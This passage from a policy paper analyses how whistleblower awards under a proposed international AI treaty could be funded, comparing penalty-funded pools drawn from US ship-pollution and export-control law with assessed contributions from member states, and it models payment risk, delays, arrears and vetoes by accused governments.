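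Awards cannot easily bankrupt the fund because each one comes out of a fine already deposited there and is smaller than that fine. The SEC's fund lacks this safeguard because it may pay an award years after the matching penalty has gone to investors or to the Treasury.

The drafting leaves some doubt about which fines count. A fine counts only if the department collected it in a case it brought itself, so the proceeds of a criminal prosecution by the Justice Department might not go into the new fund. Money due to two existing funds, for victims of terrorism and victims of crime, is also excluded. But another clause exempts the new fund's money from the crime victims' fund, and it is unclear how the two provisions fit together.

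The department can spend what is left after awards on investigating reports, training staff and running the portal. Once it has paid all outstanding awards, it can also spend the money on general enforcement of export controls, which gives it an interest in large fines. At the end of each fiscal year, unspent money goes to the Treasury, except what the department estimates it will need for outstanding awards.

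The fund has no upper limit in dollars, but the yearly transfer prevents it from building up a reserve. For example, if the department collected a $40 million fine in one year, paid a $12 million award and spent $3 million on running the programme, the remaining $25 million would be spent on enforcement or transferred to the Treasury by the start of the next year.

This arrangement is reasonable for a national agency because its awards never exceed its fines. It would be a poor model for a treaty body that wants to reward reports that produce no fine. Such a body would need to change the text so that the surplus stays in the fund and awards depend on a confirmed breach instead of a collected fine.

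### Whether the programme would pay for itself

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has claimed that a reward programme of this kind would pay for itself. This is true of the awards, because the department never owes an informant more than 30 per cent of money it already has. Whether the programme would also cover its running costs depends on several things that nobody can yet measure.

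Let F be the fines collected each year in cases that come from informants, a the share paid as awards, s the share of those fines that the department would have collected anyway, and C the yearly running cost. The programme covers its costs if

F × (1 − s − a) ≥ C

Suppose the programme costs $3 million a year to run and every award is the full 30 per cent. If the department would have collected none of the fines without informants, it needs to collect about $4.3 million a year to cover the programme's costs. If it would have collected 30 per cent of them anyway, it needs $7.5 million. If it would have collected 70 per cent or more, the programme cannot cover its costs at this award rate, because it pays informants at least as much as their reports bring in.

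The bill does much to keep s low. Informants must provide information that the department has from no other source, and their reports must lead to a fine. They could still receive an award for something investigators were about to discover themselves, but this should be uncommon.

Whether the department can collect the fines is much less certain. A large American distributor would probably pay, but a shell company in another country might have no assets that American officials can reach. If the department collects only a fifth of the fines it imposes, it would have to impose $37.5 million a year to collect $7.5 million. The people who know most about chip smuggling may work for the companies least likely to pay, so the reports that matter most for security could bring in the least money.

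The running cost could also turn out higher. Someone has to decide whether each report is credible, and an award of several million dollars attracts many reports. Reviewing a thousand reports a year at ten hours each would occupy about six full-time employees, before anyone began to investigate. The bill allows the department to bar people who have submitted several reports that were not credible. It might need to use this power, since two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips in a year.

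The bill could still be a good use of money. Keeping 10,000 advanced chips away from a rival's military could be worth far more than any fine, and F does not include that benefit. But a fund financed by penalties can spend only the cash it collects, which may not cover the programme's cost even if the programme is well worth it.

### The first years of a new programme

A new programme has no penalties to draw on when it opens. Under the chip bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security would pay the early expenses from its existing budget until the fund receives its first deposit. The department would have 120 days to set up the programme and its portal, and 60 days to judge whether each report is credible. If somebody reported on the last day allowed for opening the portal, the department would have to decide whether to investigate within about six months of the bill becoming law. It would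 then have to act with urgency and finish within a "reasonable amount of time", but it would have no fixed deadline for imposing a fine or paying an award.

The CFTC's programme dates from the 2010 law, but the agency made its first award only in 2014, so the earliest informants waited up to four years to see anyone paid. The US Treasury has also been slow with its programme for reports of money laundering, and proposed the rules only on 30 March 2026. People considering a report can hardly judge their chance of payment while the rules are still a draft.

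The bureau can use its existing budget because it is part of a government that already funds export enforcement. A treaty body would have to ask its members for similar funding. The bureau's budget would mainly cover staff and the portal in the first years, since no award is due until a fine has been paid.

For an AI agreement, the wait could be much longer than four years. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one valid report arrives every five years on average, and that three years pass between a report and the collection of a penalty. A violator-funded pool, whose award money comes only from penalties already collected, would then have received something by the end of its fifth year only if a valid report had arrived in the first two years. The chance that it has received money by then is about 33 per cent, or about 18 per cent if only half of violators pay.

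While the pool is empty, it can pay informants only a share of the penalty from the violator they reported. An informant who reports a solvent firm might still be paid after a wait. If the firm is bankrupt, the award would have to come from money left over from earlier penalties after the informants in those cases were paid, and in the first years there may be none.

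## Using penalties on AI firms to fund a treaty's awards

Even if a treaty body cannot fine anyone, fines might still fund awards, because its member states can impose and collect them. Each state could pay informants directly from the penalties it collects for breaches of the agreement, or send part of those penalties to the treaty body, which would then pay the informants.

It is easier for each country to pay awards from the penalties it collects, and the United States has done something similar for decades under a treaty on ship pollution. Transferring penalties to a treaty body would be harder to negotiate, but money collected in one country could then fund an award to an informant in another. Either way, the money has to come from fines that violators pay.

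### Awards for reporting ship pollution

MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, restricts what ships may discharge at sea. The United States implements it through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a 1980 law that covers American ships, and foreign ships in American ports and waters, according to *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents informants. Under the United States Code's *Penalties for violations*, a court may give up to half of the criminal fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. Officials may also pay informants up to half of a civil penalty, which requires no criminal trial, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the law.

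In most cases, a ship's engineers pump untreated oily water into the sea and leave the discharge out of the oil record book that every ship must keep. When the ship reaches an American port, a crew member shows the Coast Guard photographs or videos. Raanan (2022), in *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases*, explains that prosecutors often charge the company with keeping false records instead, because the discharge may have happened outside American jurisdiction.

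In one such case, the Japanese company Misuga Kaiun pleaded guilty and was fined $1.5 million. Prosecutors asked the judge to give the informant, Emmanuel Nestal, the maximum of $750,000. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida awarded him $375,000 in *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. Ltd* (2020). The judge noted that Nestal had taken part in at least one illegal discharge, that other crew members had also helped investigators, and that the company had promised not to retaliate. The clerk was to pay him only after the company had paid its fine.

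The share that informants receive varies a great deal. These cases come from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's list, except for the Princess case, which comes from the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*:

| Company | Penalty | Total awards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGL Moon Marshall | $1.65 million | $825,000 to two people | 50% |
| Misuga Kaiun | $1.5 million | $375,000 to one person | 25% |
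| Diana Wilhelmsen Management | $2 million | $450,000 to three people | 22.5% |
| Pacific Carriers | $12 million | $1 million to one person | 8% |
| Princess Cruise Lines | $40 million | $1 million to one person | 2.5% |
| Chartworld and a co-defendant | $1.8 million | $25,000 to one person | 1.4% |

The Chartworld award was small because the informant did not cooperate at first. Princess paid by far the largest penalty, but only $2 million of it was a fine under the ship-pollution law, at $500,000 for each of four counts. The $1 million award, half of that fine, was therefore the most the judge could give.

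The law firm's list gives both the fine and the awards for ten cases from 2018 to 2021. In those cases, 34 people shared about $5.7 million, or 21 per cent of the fines. The average of about $168,000 per person may be a large sum for a seafarer, but it is less than 2 per cent of the illustrative $10 million that an AI researcher might lose by reporting.

Prosecutions have continued. *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) reports a combined fine on the company and the owner of the container ship MSC Samira III. If the whole sum counted as a ship-pollution fine, the court could award informants up to $875,000. But neither this report nor The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case* mentions an informant or an award, and an ordinary inspection may have uncovered the crew's conduct.

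Awards paid from penalties can take years to arrive. A crew member told the Coast Guard through social media about a discharge from the Gannet Bulker near New Orleans in March 2021. The court fined the ship's manager $1.75 million on 16 October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* (2026). Even a prompt award after that sentence would have come more than four and a half years after the discharge.

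### What an AI agreement could copy from the shipping law

The shipping law's most useful feature is that it can be enforced without action by the country where a ship is registered. American prosecutors could charge the manager of the Gannet Bulker, which flies the flag of the Marshall Islands, because the ship was in American waters. The MIRI draft instead relies on the state where an AI firm operates, which may want to protect the firm.

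An AI agreement could let states fine developers that train their models elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains its models in one country and sells access to them in another. The second country could require every developer that sells there to certify that it has obeyed the training limits, and fine those that lie. It would not need to punish the training run itself, just as American prosecutors do not need to punish a discharge on the high seas.

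American bribery cases suggest that a country with a large market can impose heavy penalties on foreign firms for conduct abroad. The Swedish telecoms company Telia paid $965 million over bribes in Uzbekistan, and the Swiss commodity trader Glencore paid $1.1 billion over bribes in several countries, including Nigeria and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *How to Build a Successful Anti-Corruption and Whistleblower Program* (2025). Its author, Stephen Kohn, is a partner in the law firm that keeps the list of shipping cases. Both companies had a reason to settle with American authorities, which a secret military laboratory that sells nothing abroad would lack.

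Copying the shipping law would also mean deciding where an informant has to report first. In one case, a judge gave $225,000 to the main informant, Jaroslav Hornof, whose evidence was key to the conviction. Prosecutors had asked for a smaller award or none because he had not gone to American authorities first, according to the Portland Press Herald. The Princess engineer also reported abroad, to the British coastguard agency, which passed his evidence to the Americans, and he received the maximum. Prosecutors could make the same argument against an AI engineer who used the treaty body's confidential channel, so the agreement should say that a report to the treaty body counts as a report to every party.

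Few states would create awards without an obligation to do so. National Law Review reports that the great majority have refused to pass award laws on the American model. By December 2025, more than 60 campaign groups and human rights defenders from 30 countries had endorsed a proposal for parties to the UN anti-corruption convention to adopt such laws. Those parties already have a treaty and already fine companies for bribery, so their reluctance to pay informants must have a cause other than the lack of either. One possible cause is the worry, raised by Scher and colleagues, about paying citizens to defect.

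### Four conditions for passing money to the treaty body

If a state were to send part of its penalties to the treaty body, four things would have to happen in order:

1. The state's law must provide for a fine for the breach.
2. The state must impose the fine.
3. The violator must pay it.
4. The state must pass on the agreed share.

The MIRI draft never requires a fine, so it does not guarantee even the first condition. An agreement that funded awards from penalties would have to require fines, including for illegal training runs and hidden chips.

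For illustration, suppose that the law allows a $100 million fine. Suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance that the state imposes it, a 70 per cent chance that the violator then pays in full, and an agreement to pass on 30 per cent. The treaty body can expect

$100 million × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = $12.6 million

Expected penalty revenue of $12.6 million per case is slightly more than the $11.4 million award that a prompt and reliable scheme would need for an informant who loses $10 million, so penalties look sufficient on average. But in any individual case, the treaty body would receive either $30 million, with a probability of 42 per cent, or nothing.

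An informant who can be paid only from that case therefore has at best a 42 per cent chance of an award. If payment takes four years, the award must be about $29 million to offset a $10 million loss, which would use almost all of the $30 million share of the penalty. If inspectors can also confirm only 60 per cent of true reports, the award must be about $48 million, which exceeds that share.

Awards paid by a national government have the same weakness. If the state keeps the whole $100 million penalty and gives the informant 30 per cent, the informant still has a 42 per cent chance of receiving $30 million. Sending money to the treaty body helps only if the body can use the surplus from one case to pay an informant in another.

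If there are two such cases, each with an informant who is owed $11.4 million, a single transfer of $30 million would cover both awards, and the chance that at least one violator pays is 66 per cent. With three cases, the awards total $34.2 million, so at least two violators must pay, and the chance of that is only 38 per cent. Adding cases does not make the pool much safer when its average income is so close to its average cost. A larger share of each penalty would help. If states passed on half, one payment of $50 million would cover all three awards, and the chance of receiving at least one would be 80 per cent.

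There is some precedent for states passing on fines. According to National Law Review, the United States has shared more than $14 billion with foreign law enforcement agencies that helped it in bribery cases. The treaty body could claim a share on similar grounds when its inspectors had supplied the evidence. In the Princess case, $1 million of the penalty went to environmental projects in British waters. The Justice Department does not describe this as a payment for Britain's help in its account of the case, but the British agency had received the first report and carried out the first inspection.

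Neither example involves a standing obligation to fund an international body. Legislators might resist sending money from a national treasury to foreign officials every time a domestic company broke the rules. If the original agreement didn't require these transfers, adding the requirement later would be difficult. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, an amendment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block it.

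### Who would pay in the five test cases

For illustration, the table assumes a 30 per cent share, and a $100 million fine wherever the state imposes one for a completed breach.

| Case | What happens to the penalty | Money for awards |
|---|---|---|
| A. Solvent firm, fined by its own state | The firm pays in full | $30 million |
| B. Firm that cannot pay | The state recovers $1 million | $300,000 |
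| C. Government laboratory or protected firm | The state imposes no penalty | Nothing |
| D. Breach prevented | At most, a small fine for the attempt | Little or nothing |
| E. State outside the agreement | No party has a law that applies | Nothing |

Only Case A produces enough money. Even in that case, the state might imprison the managers or close the laboratory instead of fining the firm. Either punishment could satisfy the agreement and deter other firms, but without a fine the informant would receive nothing.

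Case B is easier to manage in shipping because a ship is valuable and the authorities can keep it in port. American officials detained the MSC Samira III, for example, for 13 days. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chips. A state that seized and sold even part of a $300 million cluster could pay a large award. But Article V of the MIRI draft bans the resale of components from decommissioned chips without the technical body's permission, and any large buyer would need a monitored facility. And because the start-up in Case B rented its chips, the state would have to take them from a cloud company that might be innocent.

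If the cloud company had ignored clear signs of an illegal run, the state could fine it as well. That would bring Case B closer to Case A, since companies that own thousands of chips usually have money. The rule would also discourage developers from putting a risky project into a subsidiary with no assets. Without the rule, a developer could do this to ensure that anyone who reported the subsidiary got nothing.

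Case C can raise money only if another state fines the protected firm. Another state could do so over a false certificate, as described above, if the firm sells its services abroad. A government laboratory has no customers, and a fine on a ministry would only move money from one part of the state's budget to another.

Case D is the worst fit for a scheme that pays from fines. The American shipping law pays for information that leads to a conviction or a civil penalty, so a report that prevents the offence may earn nothing. Critics say the awards discourage seafarers from stopping pollution themselves, according to Lloyd's List's *Magic pipes and whistleblowers*. Likewise, a technician who persuaded a manager to cancel a hidden cluster would give up any claim to an award, while a colleague who let the project go ahead and then reported it might receive a large one.

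In Case E, a party could fine a foreign laboratory that sold services in its market, as the United States fines foreign companies for bribery. It could not fine a foreign laboratory that served only its home government.

### How penalty caps limit awards

Most laws cap each penalty, and whether the cap is a fixed sum or a share of the firm's turnover can matter more to an informant than the percentage of the penalty they receive. Suppose one AI law caps a penalty at $1 million and another at 3 per cent of a firm's annual turnover. Under the first law, an award of 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. Under the second, a firm with a turnover of $50 billion could face a $1.5 billion penalty, so the award could be $150 million to $450 million.

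Neither range includes the $11.4 million award. The first might cover the losses of an electrician who wired a data centre, but it is too low to cover a senior researcher's. The second is at least 13 times what the researcher needs.

A percentage cap also yields too little from small developers. A cap of three per cent of turnover allows the $38 million penalty needed for that award only if the firm has sales of almost $1.3 billion. A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing unless the law also set a fixed minimum penalty. A fixed cap allows larger penalties if it applies to each violation rather than to the whole case, but with a cap of $1 million per violation, the state would still need to prove 38 violations to fund one researcher's award.

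American prosecutors have faced a similar limit. The US Department of Justice reports that the companies that operated the tanker P/S Dream received a $2 million criminal penalty. Marine Log's *Whistleblowers could collect $500K in tanker pollution case* explains that the court could award the informants at most $500,000, because the award depended only on the part of the penalty imposed under the ship-pollution law. A further $500,000 of the penalty was for environmental projects.

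Penalties and awards have different purposes, so a larger penalty would not solve the problem. To deter a firm, the expected penalty has to exceed the expected gain. If an illegal run would bring in $200 million and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the fine must be more than $800 million. An award only has to cover the informant's loss, adjusted for delay and uncertainty. Thirty per cent of an $800 million fine is $240 million, about 21 times the $11.4 million award.

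Tying awards to penalties pays too much for reports about rich firms and too little for reports about poor ones. Underpaying is the more serious error because a poor firm can do as much harm as a rich one. If a start-up with $2 million rented enough chips to train a dangerous model, an award of 30 per cent of the penalty would be only $600,000 even if the penalty took everything the firm owned.

Very large awards would also attract weak reports. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, unless the Executive Council changes the limit. If weak reports used up several of these inspections, fewer would remain for well-founded ones. Capping awards would reduce this risk, and the money left over from rich violators' penalties could fund awards to people who report violators that cannot pay.

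### Informants who wait for a bigger fine

If an award is a percentage of the fine, and the fine grows with the breach, an informant may gain by waiting. Let g be the monthly growth of the expected award, h the monthly chance that someone else exposes the breach, and r the monthly interest rate. Waiting another month pays if

(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1 + r

Suppose the fine, and so the award, is proportional to the computation used in an illegal training run that proceeds at a steady pace. The award doubles during the second month, so g is 100 per cent. At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, an informant at the end of the first month gains by waiting another month unless the chance of losing the award to someone else is about 50 per cent or more. During the third month the award grows by only half, so at the end of the second month the informant should report if that chance is at least about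 a third. Under a fixed award, g is zero and the informant never gains by waiting.

Delay may be much more dangerous in AI than in shipping. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run in little more than a day. In a month, they would do about 27 times as much computation. If an informant waited a month for a larger award, the model might already be finished and copied by the time they reported it.

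Raanan reports the criticism that crews may let breaches continue until the ship reaches an American port, but it is unclear how common this is. Engineers on the ship Achilleus bypassed the pollution equipment at least 40 times over 16 months before the case that earned three informants a total of $500,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. But a seafarer on the open ocean may have no safe way to report anything, and may fear the chief engineer as much as they want the money. These cases cannot show which reason mattered more.

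The treaty could pay a fixed amount for a confirmed breach and reduce it for each month that an informant waited without a good reason. The SEC already cuts awards for delay. The treaty body should make an exception for people who had no safe opportunity to report; otherwise, the reduction would punish those in the most danger. It could also pay the full award for a report that prevents a run, so that informants would have no financial reason to let the breach happen first.

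### States that go easy on their own firms

A state that fines its own company and keeps the money loses little as a country, since the money only moves from the company to the government. If the state has to pass on 30 per cent to the treaty's award fund, a $100 million fine sends $30 million abroad. Because this loss grows with the fine, governments have a reason to impose smaller fines, especially on firms they regard as national champions.

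A government could also punish the firm in a way that produces no money for awards. It might order the company to spend $100 million on safety research at home and claim that this was as severe as a fine. American courts already direct parts of ship-pollution penalties to public purposes. Princess paid $10 million of its $40 million penalty towards community projects. In another case on Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's list, Pacific International Lines paid $2 million of a $3 million penalty to a wildlife foundation. The law does not require judges to count these payments when they calculate awards.

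The agreement could close part of this gap by defining penalties to include any payment or spending that a state orders as punishment. But a state could still decide that no breach had occurred, and a minimum fine would not prevent this.

A better safeguard is to separate the award from the national penalty. Once the treaty body confirmed a breach, the state where it happened would owe a fixed sum, such as $11.4 million, whether or not it fined the firm. The state would save nothing by being lenient, and it could recover the cost from the violator. But its taxpayers would then be guaranteeing the award, and a state running the illegal project itself would probably refuse to pay. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could also prevent the Council from confirming the breach.

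### Income that falls as firms obey the rules

A scheme that deters breaches also reduces the fines that pay for it. If valid reports fall from one every five years to one every twenty, and the expected transfer is $12.6 million per case, the treaty body's average income falls from about $2.5 million a year to about $0.6 million.

Fewer breaches would mean less income from penalties but also fewer informants to pay, so the average income per award would not change. Running costs would not fall at the same rate, because the treaty body would still need secure reporting channels and staff who could assess a report at any time. If those cost $2 million a year, the income from one case in twenty years would cover less than a third of the bill.

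The fall in income also makes it less likely that money will be available when a report arrives. The treaty body may have received nothing for decades, and the next informant's award would depend entirely on whether the next violator could pay. Employees and firms considering a breach would know this, so the promise of an award would become less credible as violations became rarer.

Keeping the penalty money left over from each case would help fund later awards, provided that member states did not take it back in years with few cases. But there would be no surplus to pay the first informant, and an agreement that worked well from the start might never build one up. Running costs should therefore come from the regular budget.

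### Judges who profit from a guilty verdict

A treaty body funded by penalties gains money when it finds a firm guilty. In the example above, it would receive $30 million for confirming a breach by a solvent firm and nothing for clearing the firm. Even if its inspectors were honest, the accused state could point to the money and ask other parties to ignore the finding. This would be especially damaging in an AI agreement, where a finding can lead to sanctions or even an attack on a data centre.

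Penalties can also replace the contributions that pay for a treaty body's ordinary work. If member states cut their contributions by a dollar for each dollar of penalties, the body has no more money overall but depends on convictions to pay its staff. The export-control bill discussed earlier creates a similar temptation to seek fines, because it lets the department spend what is left of them on enforcement.

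Informants would also have a stake in the outcome. George Chalos, a lawyer quoted by Raanan, asks how many reports of ship pollution come from greed or vindictiveness. Nobody seems to have counted such reports. Even the total number of reports is uncertain, because the Coast Guard would not estimate how many of its cases start with informants. An investigation prompted by a false accusation can delay a ship, and its owner may not recover the losses even if the case collapses.

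The agreement can limit these problems by keeping the money away from the people who decide whether a breach occurred. Penalty income should pay only for awards, not inspectors' salaries. A separate panel could set the award after the finding, with no power to change the finding. The award should also depend on physical evidence where possible. If inspectors find 10,000 undeclared chips in a building, they can check the serial numbers, and the result does not depend on whether an informant wanted the money.

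## Contributions from member states

A treaty body that relies on fines to fund awards has no money for them when the violator is poor, protected by its government or caught before it has done anything. Governments could fund the awards instead, through the assessed contributions that members of an international organisation usually owe whether or not anyone has broken the rules. Under the MIRI draft, these contributions are the treaty body's only income. The contributions could fund an award only if governments paid on time, including a government whose own laboratory the informant had reported.

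### How organisations set and collect contributions

An organisation's members adopt a budget and divide it among themselves according to a scale, usually based on ability to pay. The United Nations' regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22 per cent and China 20 per cent, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). A member that misses the due date is in arrears. The organisation cannot seize the money, so its strongest sanction is usually suspending the member's vote. At the North Atlantic Salmon Conservation Organization (NASCO), a party loses its right to take part in decisions after two years without paying, according to NASCO's *Report of the Inter-Sessional Meeting of the Finance and Administration Committee* (2026). The MIRI draft's article on funding has no rule about arrears.

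Members of a new organisation have to negotiate how to divide its budget. The *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026), from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, describes how governments handled this for a planned centre on disputes between states and foreign investors. They compared three ways of dividing a notional budget of $4.5 million. Two sorted states into groups and charged every state in a group the same amount. The third started from each state's share of the UN budget and capped its bill, at 1 per cent of the centre's budget for the least developed countries and 10 per cent for the states that pay the UN most. Some governments preferred equal charges because they would know their bills in advance. Others objected that equal charges would weigh more heavily on poor countries, and the meeting recommended the third model.

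The $23 million reserve for two awards would be about 0.7 per cent of the UN's regular budget, but five times the notional budget of the planned investment centre. An inspectorate that tracks AI chips around the world would almost certainly cost more than that centre, so the governments concerned should be able to afford the reserve.

### Why a yearly budget line does not suit awards

A yearly budget works well for salaries, which cost about the same every month. An award is a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if a particular event happens. If one valid claim arrives every five years on average, the chance of a claim in any given year is 18 per cent. A treaty body that budgeted for the average cost, about $2.3 million a year, would have enough for only a fifth of the award when a claim came.

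The yearly sums would add up to a full award only if the treaty body could keep unspent money, which governments often want back. For 75 years, the UN had to credit unspent funds to its members, including those in arrears, even when the funds were unspent only because members had never paid them. The General Assembly changed this rule on 30 June 2026 (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027 (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026).

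Under a new rule, on trial for four years, the UN will keep unspent funds when a shortage of cash caused the underspending. It will still return to member states any ordinary savings that it holds in cash. Unclaimed award money would be an ordinary saving, so the rule would not protect a budget line for awards.

A treaty body could instead budget $11.4 million, enough for one full award, every year and return it if nobody claimed. This would cover every claim in 98 per cent of years, at an average net cost of about $2.1 million. But members would have to approve the sum again each year, and it would be hard to defend money that sat unused in most years while managers looked for savings. The UN Secretariat, for example, has lost 3,116 posts from its regular budget, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

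Billing the members only after an award fell due would avoid leaving money idle, but the informant would depend on how quickly they paid. In 2025, UN members paid 76.7 per cent of what they owed to the regular budget that year, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). At that rate, a bill for $11.4 million would have brought in $8.7 million by the end of the year, less than the $10 million the informant had lost.

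NASCO has a separate fund for a debt that it expects to grow to about £280,000 by 2030. In April 2026, its finance committee recommended moving £45,000 into this fund from two other funds. When the committee discussed priorities for the 2027 budget, the suggested order was staff, then operating costs, then the fund. An award reserve that relied on yearly contributions would probably rank below salaries too.

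### The case for letting states pay

The argument for contributions is that every party gains when someone exposes a breach, because an illegal AI project anywhere could endanger them all. States owe their contributions whether or not anyone is guilty, so there would be money for an award when the violator is bankrupt (Case B), the report prevents the breach (Case D), or the laboratory is in a state outside the agreement (Case E). If states pay on time, the informant can rely on the award.

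Member states share the gains from exposing other countries' breaches, but a government running a secret project gains nothing from its own exposure. Before any accusation, each party might sensibly agree to fund awards, since it expects to learn more about its rivals than they learn about it. Once accused, it has strong reason to stop funding them.

Even states that want the system to work may prefer others to pay for it, because they benefit when a breach is detected whether or not they contributed. Compulsory contributions set by a scale deal with this better than voluntary gifts.

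The main advantage of contributions over penalties is that the treaty body receives the same amount whether it convicts a firm or clears it. However, if it could spend unused award money on its own staff, it would have a small incentive to reject informants' claims. The money should therefore be usable only for awards.

Cases D and E also need a payment trigger that suits them, meaning the event that makes an award due. Case D involves no completed breach, so the trigger must include plans and attempts. In Case E, a state outside the agreement has no duty to admit inspectors, so the treaty body would need to accept other evidence, such as satellite images or intelligence gathered by the parties. Contributions would fund the awards in both cases but would not make the reports easier to verify.

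### Whether states pay on time

In 2026, only 55 of the UN's 193 members paid their regular-budget contributions in full within the 30 days allowed, and 141 had paid in full by 30 September, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, equal to nearly 45 per cent of that year's assessments, compared with about 15 per cent a decade earlier.

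The United States and China, the two governments that would fund the MIRI treaty body, owe most of the unpaid contributions to the UN regular budget. On 30 April 2026, members owed $2.80 billion, including $2.04 billion from the United States and $429 million from China. The other 191 members pay 58 per cent of that budget but accounted for only about 12 per cent of the arrears.

China and the United States both paid the UN large sums in September, by which time China had paid its whole assessment for the year. The United States paid $725 million but still owed $1.31 billion, more than a hundred times its likely share of a $23 million award reserve. It could easily afford its contributions to an AI treaty body, but it is withholding money from the UN partly as a matter of policy. American officials have spoken of putting the UN on a "starvation diet", according to NDTV.

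Other organisations have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Australia, France and Germany had paid the nuclear test-ban organisation's 2026 assessment in full by 29 March, but China and Japan had not, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). China and Japan may have paid later in the year, as China did at the UN. A United Nations (2024) report on the costs of meetings under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty found that most parties were paying, but some sums had been outstanding since 1995.

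These records may overstate the risk for an AI treaty. Governments would join it because they feared a catastrophe, and the United States might treat a body it ran jointly with China better than it treats the UN. But the MIRI treaty body would depend on only two members, compared with the UN's 193. If the United States and China split the $23 million reserve in proportion to their UN shares, the United States would owe $12.0 million and China $11.0 million. If the American payment were late, China's share could not cover one award of $11.4 million.

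Late payment also uses up reserves meant for other purposes. By October 2025, the UN had borrowed all of its Working Capital Fund and expected to need its Special Account that month, according to United Nations (2025). After that, it could borrow only the surplus of closed tribunals. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that the UN began 2026 without any liquidity reserves. A senior official later warned that cash for the regular budget would last only until mid-August, according to United Nations (2026). An award reserve in the same accounts would have been an obvious source of cash, and an informant with a valid claim would then have had to wait for the UN's members to pay.

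A state may also be unable to pay. Russia owes NASCO its contributions for 2024, 2025 and 2026. It told the finance committee that it has the money and agrees to pay, but that new British sanctions prevent the transfer. NASCO's secretary has consulted the British sanctions office, and Russia is trying to pay in euros through a bank that is not under sanctions.

If a member state that breaches an AI agreement is one of the treaty body's main contributors, sanctions or asset restrictions against it could cut off the money for the whistleblower's award just when the award is due. Any sanctions should therefore exempt payments to the treaty body.

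### When the accused government is also the payer

Case C, the government laboratory, is much harder if the government is one of the two payers. If an engineer at a secret American laboratory reported an illegal training run to the treaty body, the United States could stop the award at almost every stage under the MIRI draft. China could do the same if the laboratory were Chinese.

1. Before any report arrives, it could refuse to approve a budget that includes money for awards.
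2. It would learn of the accusation. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering, and does not say whether this overrides the duty to protect informants' identities.
3. It could block the inspection, which also needs consensus. If it agreed to one, it could still object to individual inspectors, because the inspected party must approve the team.
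4. If inspectors found the run, it could prevent the Council from declaring a violation.
5. If the technical body decided to pay the engineer anyway, it could veto that decision.
6. It could withhold its contribution and leave the account short.

It would also have influence over the Director-General, who heads the technical body, serves four years and needs the Council's consent for a second term. A Director-General who pursued the American laboratory could expect to be refused that second term.

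These powers make any award worth less to the informant by reducing the chance of payment. Suppose, for example, that there is an 80 per cent chance that the accused government blocks the award at some stage, and a 90 per cent chance of payment if it does not. The overall chance of payment is then 18 per cent, and the informant would need an award of about $57 million to offset a $10 million loss, even if the money arrived within six months. Promising $57 million would not help, because the government could block that award as easily as a smaller one.

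If the United States vetoed an inspection, the report would look more credible to China, which would also have received it. Article XII lets a party act on credible evidence, so the veto might not protect the laboratory from sabotage or attack. But the engineer would still not be paid. The two governments might also agree to overlook each other's breaches, and then nobody with a vote would object.

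The problem is smaller for other reports. If an informant exposes a hidden cluster in a third country, the United States and China both want to know, and neither has a reason to withhold the award. The same is true when an American firm breaks the rules against its own government's wishes. Contributions from the two countries could therefore fund awards for reports about most of the world, but not for reports about their own secret projects, which may be the most dangerous.

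### Paying before anyone stands accused

The simplest protection is to collect the money at the start, when neither government knows whose breach will come to light first. The agreement could require the full reserve to be deposited before it takes effect. Governments have considered a similar condition for the investment centre. UNCITRAL's list of issues to settle included a minimum level of financial contributions that members would have to reach before the centre's statute entered into force.

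A single payment of $23 million would cover all claims in only 68 per cent of ten-year periods, while $46 million would cover them in 95 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, $23 million would earn about $1.2 million a year, half the average annual cost of awards. If no claim arrived for ten years, the reserve would grow to about $37 million, enough for three awards.

Contributions would have to be non-refundable. Otherwise, governments could ask for their money back in years with few or no rewards, as UN members did with unspent funds, and a government that expected an accusation could withdraw its share first. Governments might reasonably object to tying up money indefinitely in a fund that may never pay anyone. To address this, the agreement could allow the balance to be returned only if the agreement ended and all open claims had been settled.

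Payment in advance does not ensure that the reserve will be refilled. After two awards the account would be empty, and the next contributions would be as uncertain as any others. If the first two awards had exposed American projects, for example, the United States might be reluctant to pay for a third. Multi-year commitments would give governments fewer chances to refuse, but a government could still fail to pay what it had promised.

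One response is to suspend the vote of a government that does not pay. States seem to value their votes. In September, the United States paid the UN enough to remove an immediate threat to its General Assembly vote in 2027, though the timing does not prove that this was why it paid. It still owed about 1.7 years of contributions, so a government can keep its vote while owing a great deal. For awards, the deadline would have to be a few months rather than the UN's two years.

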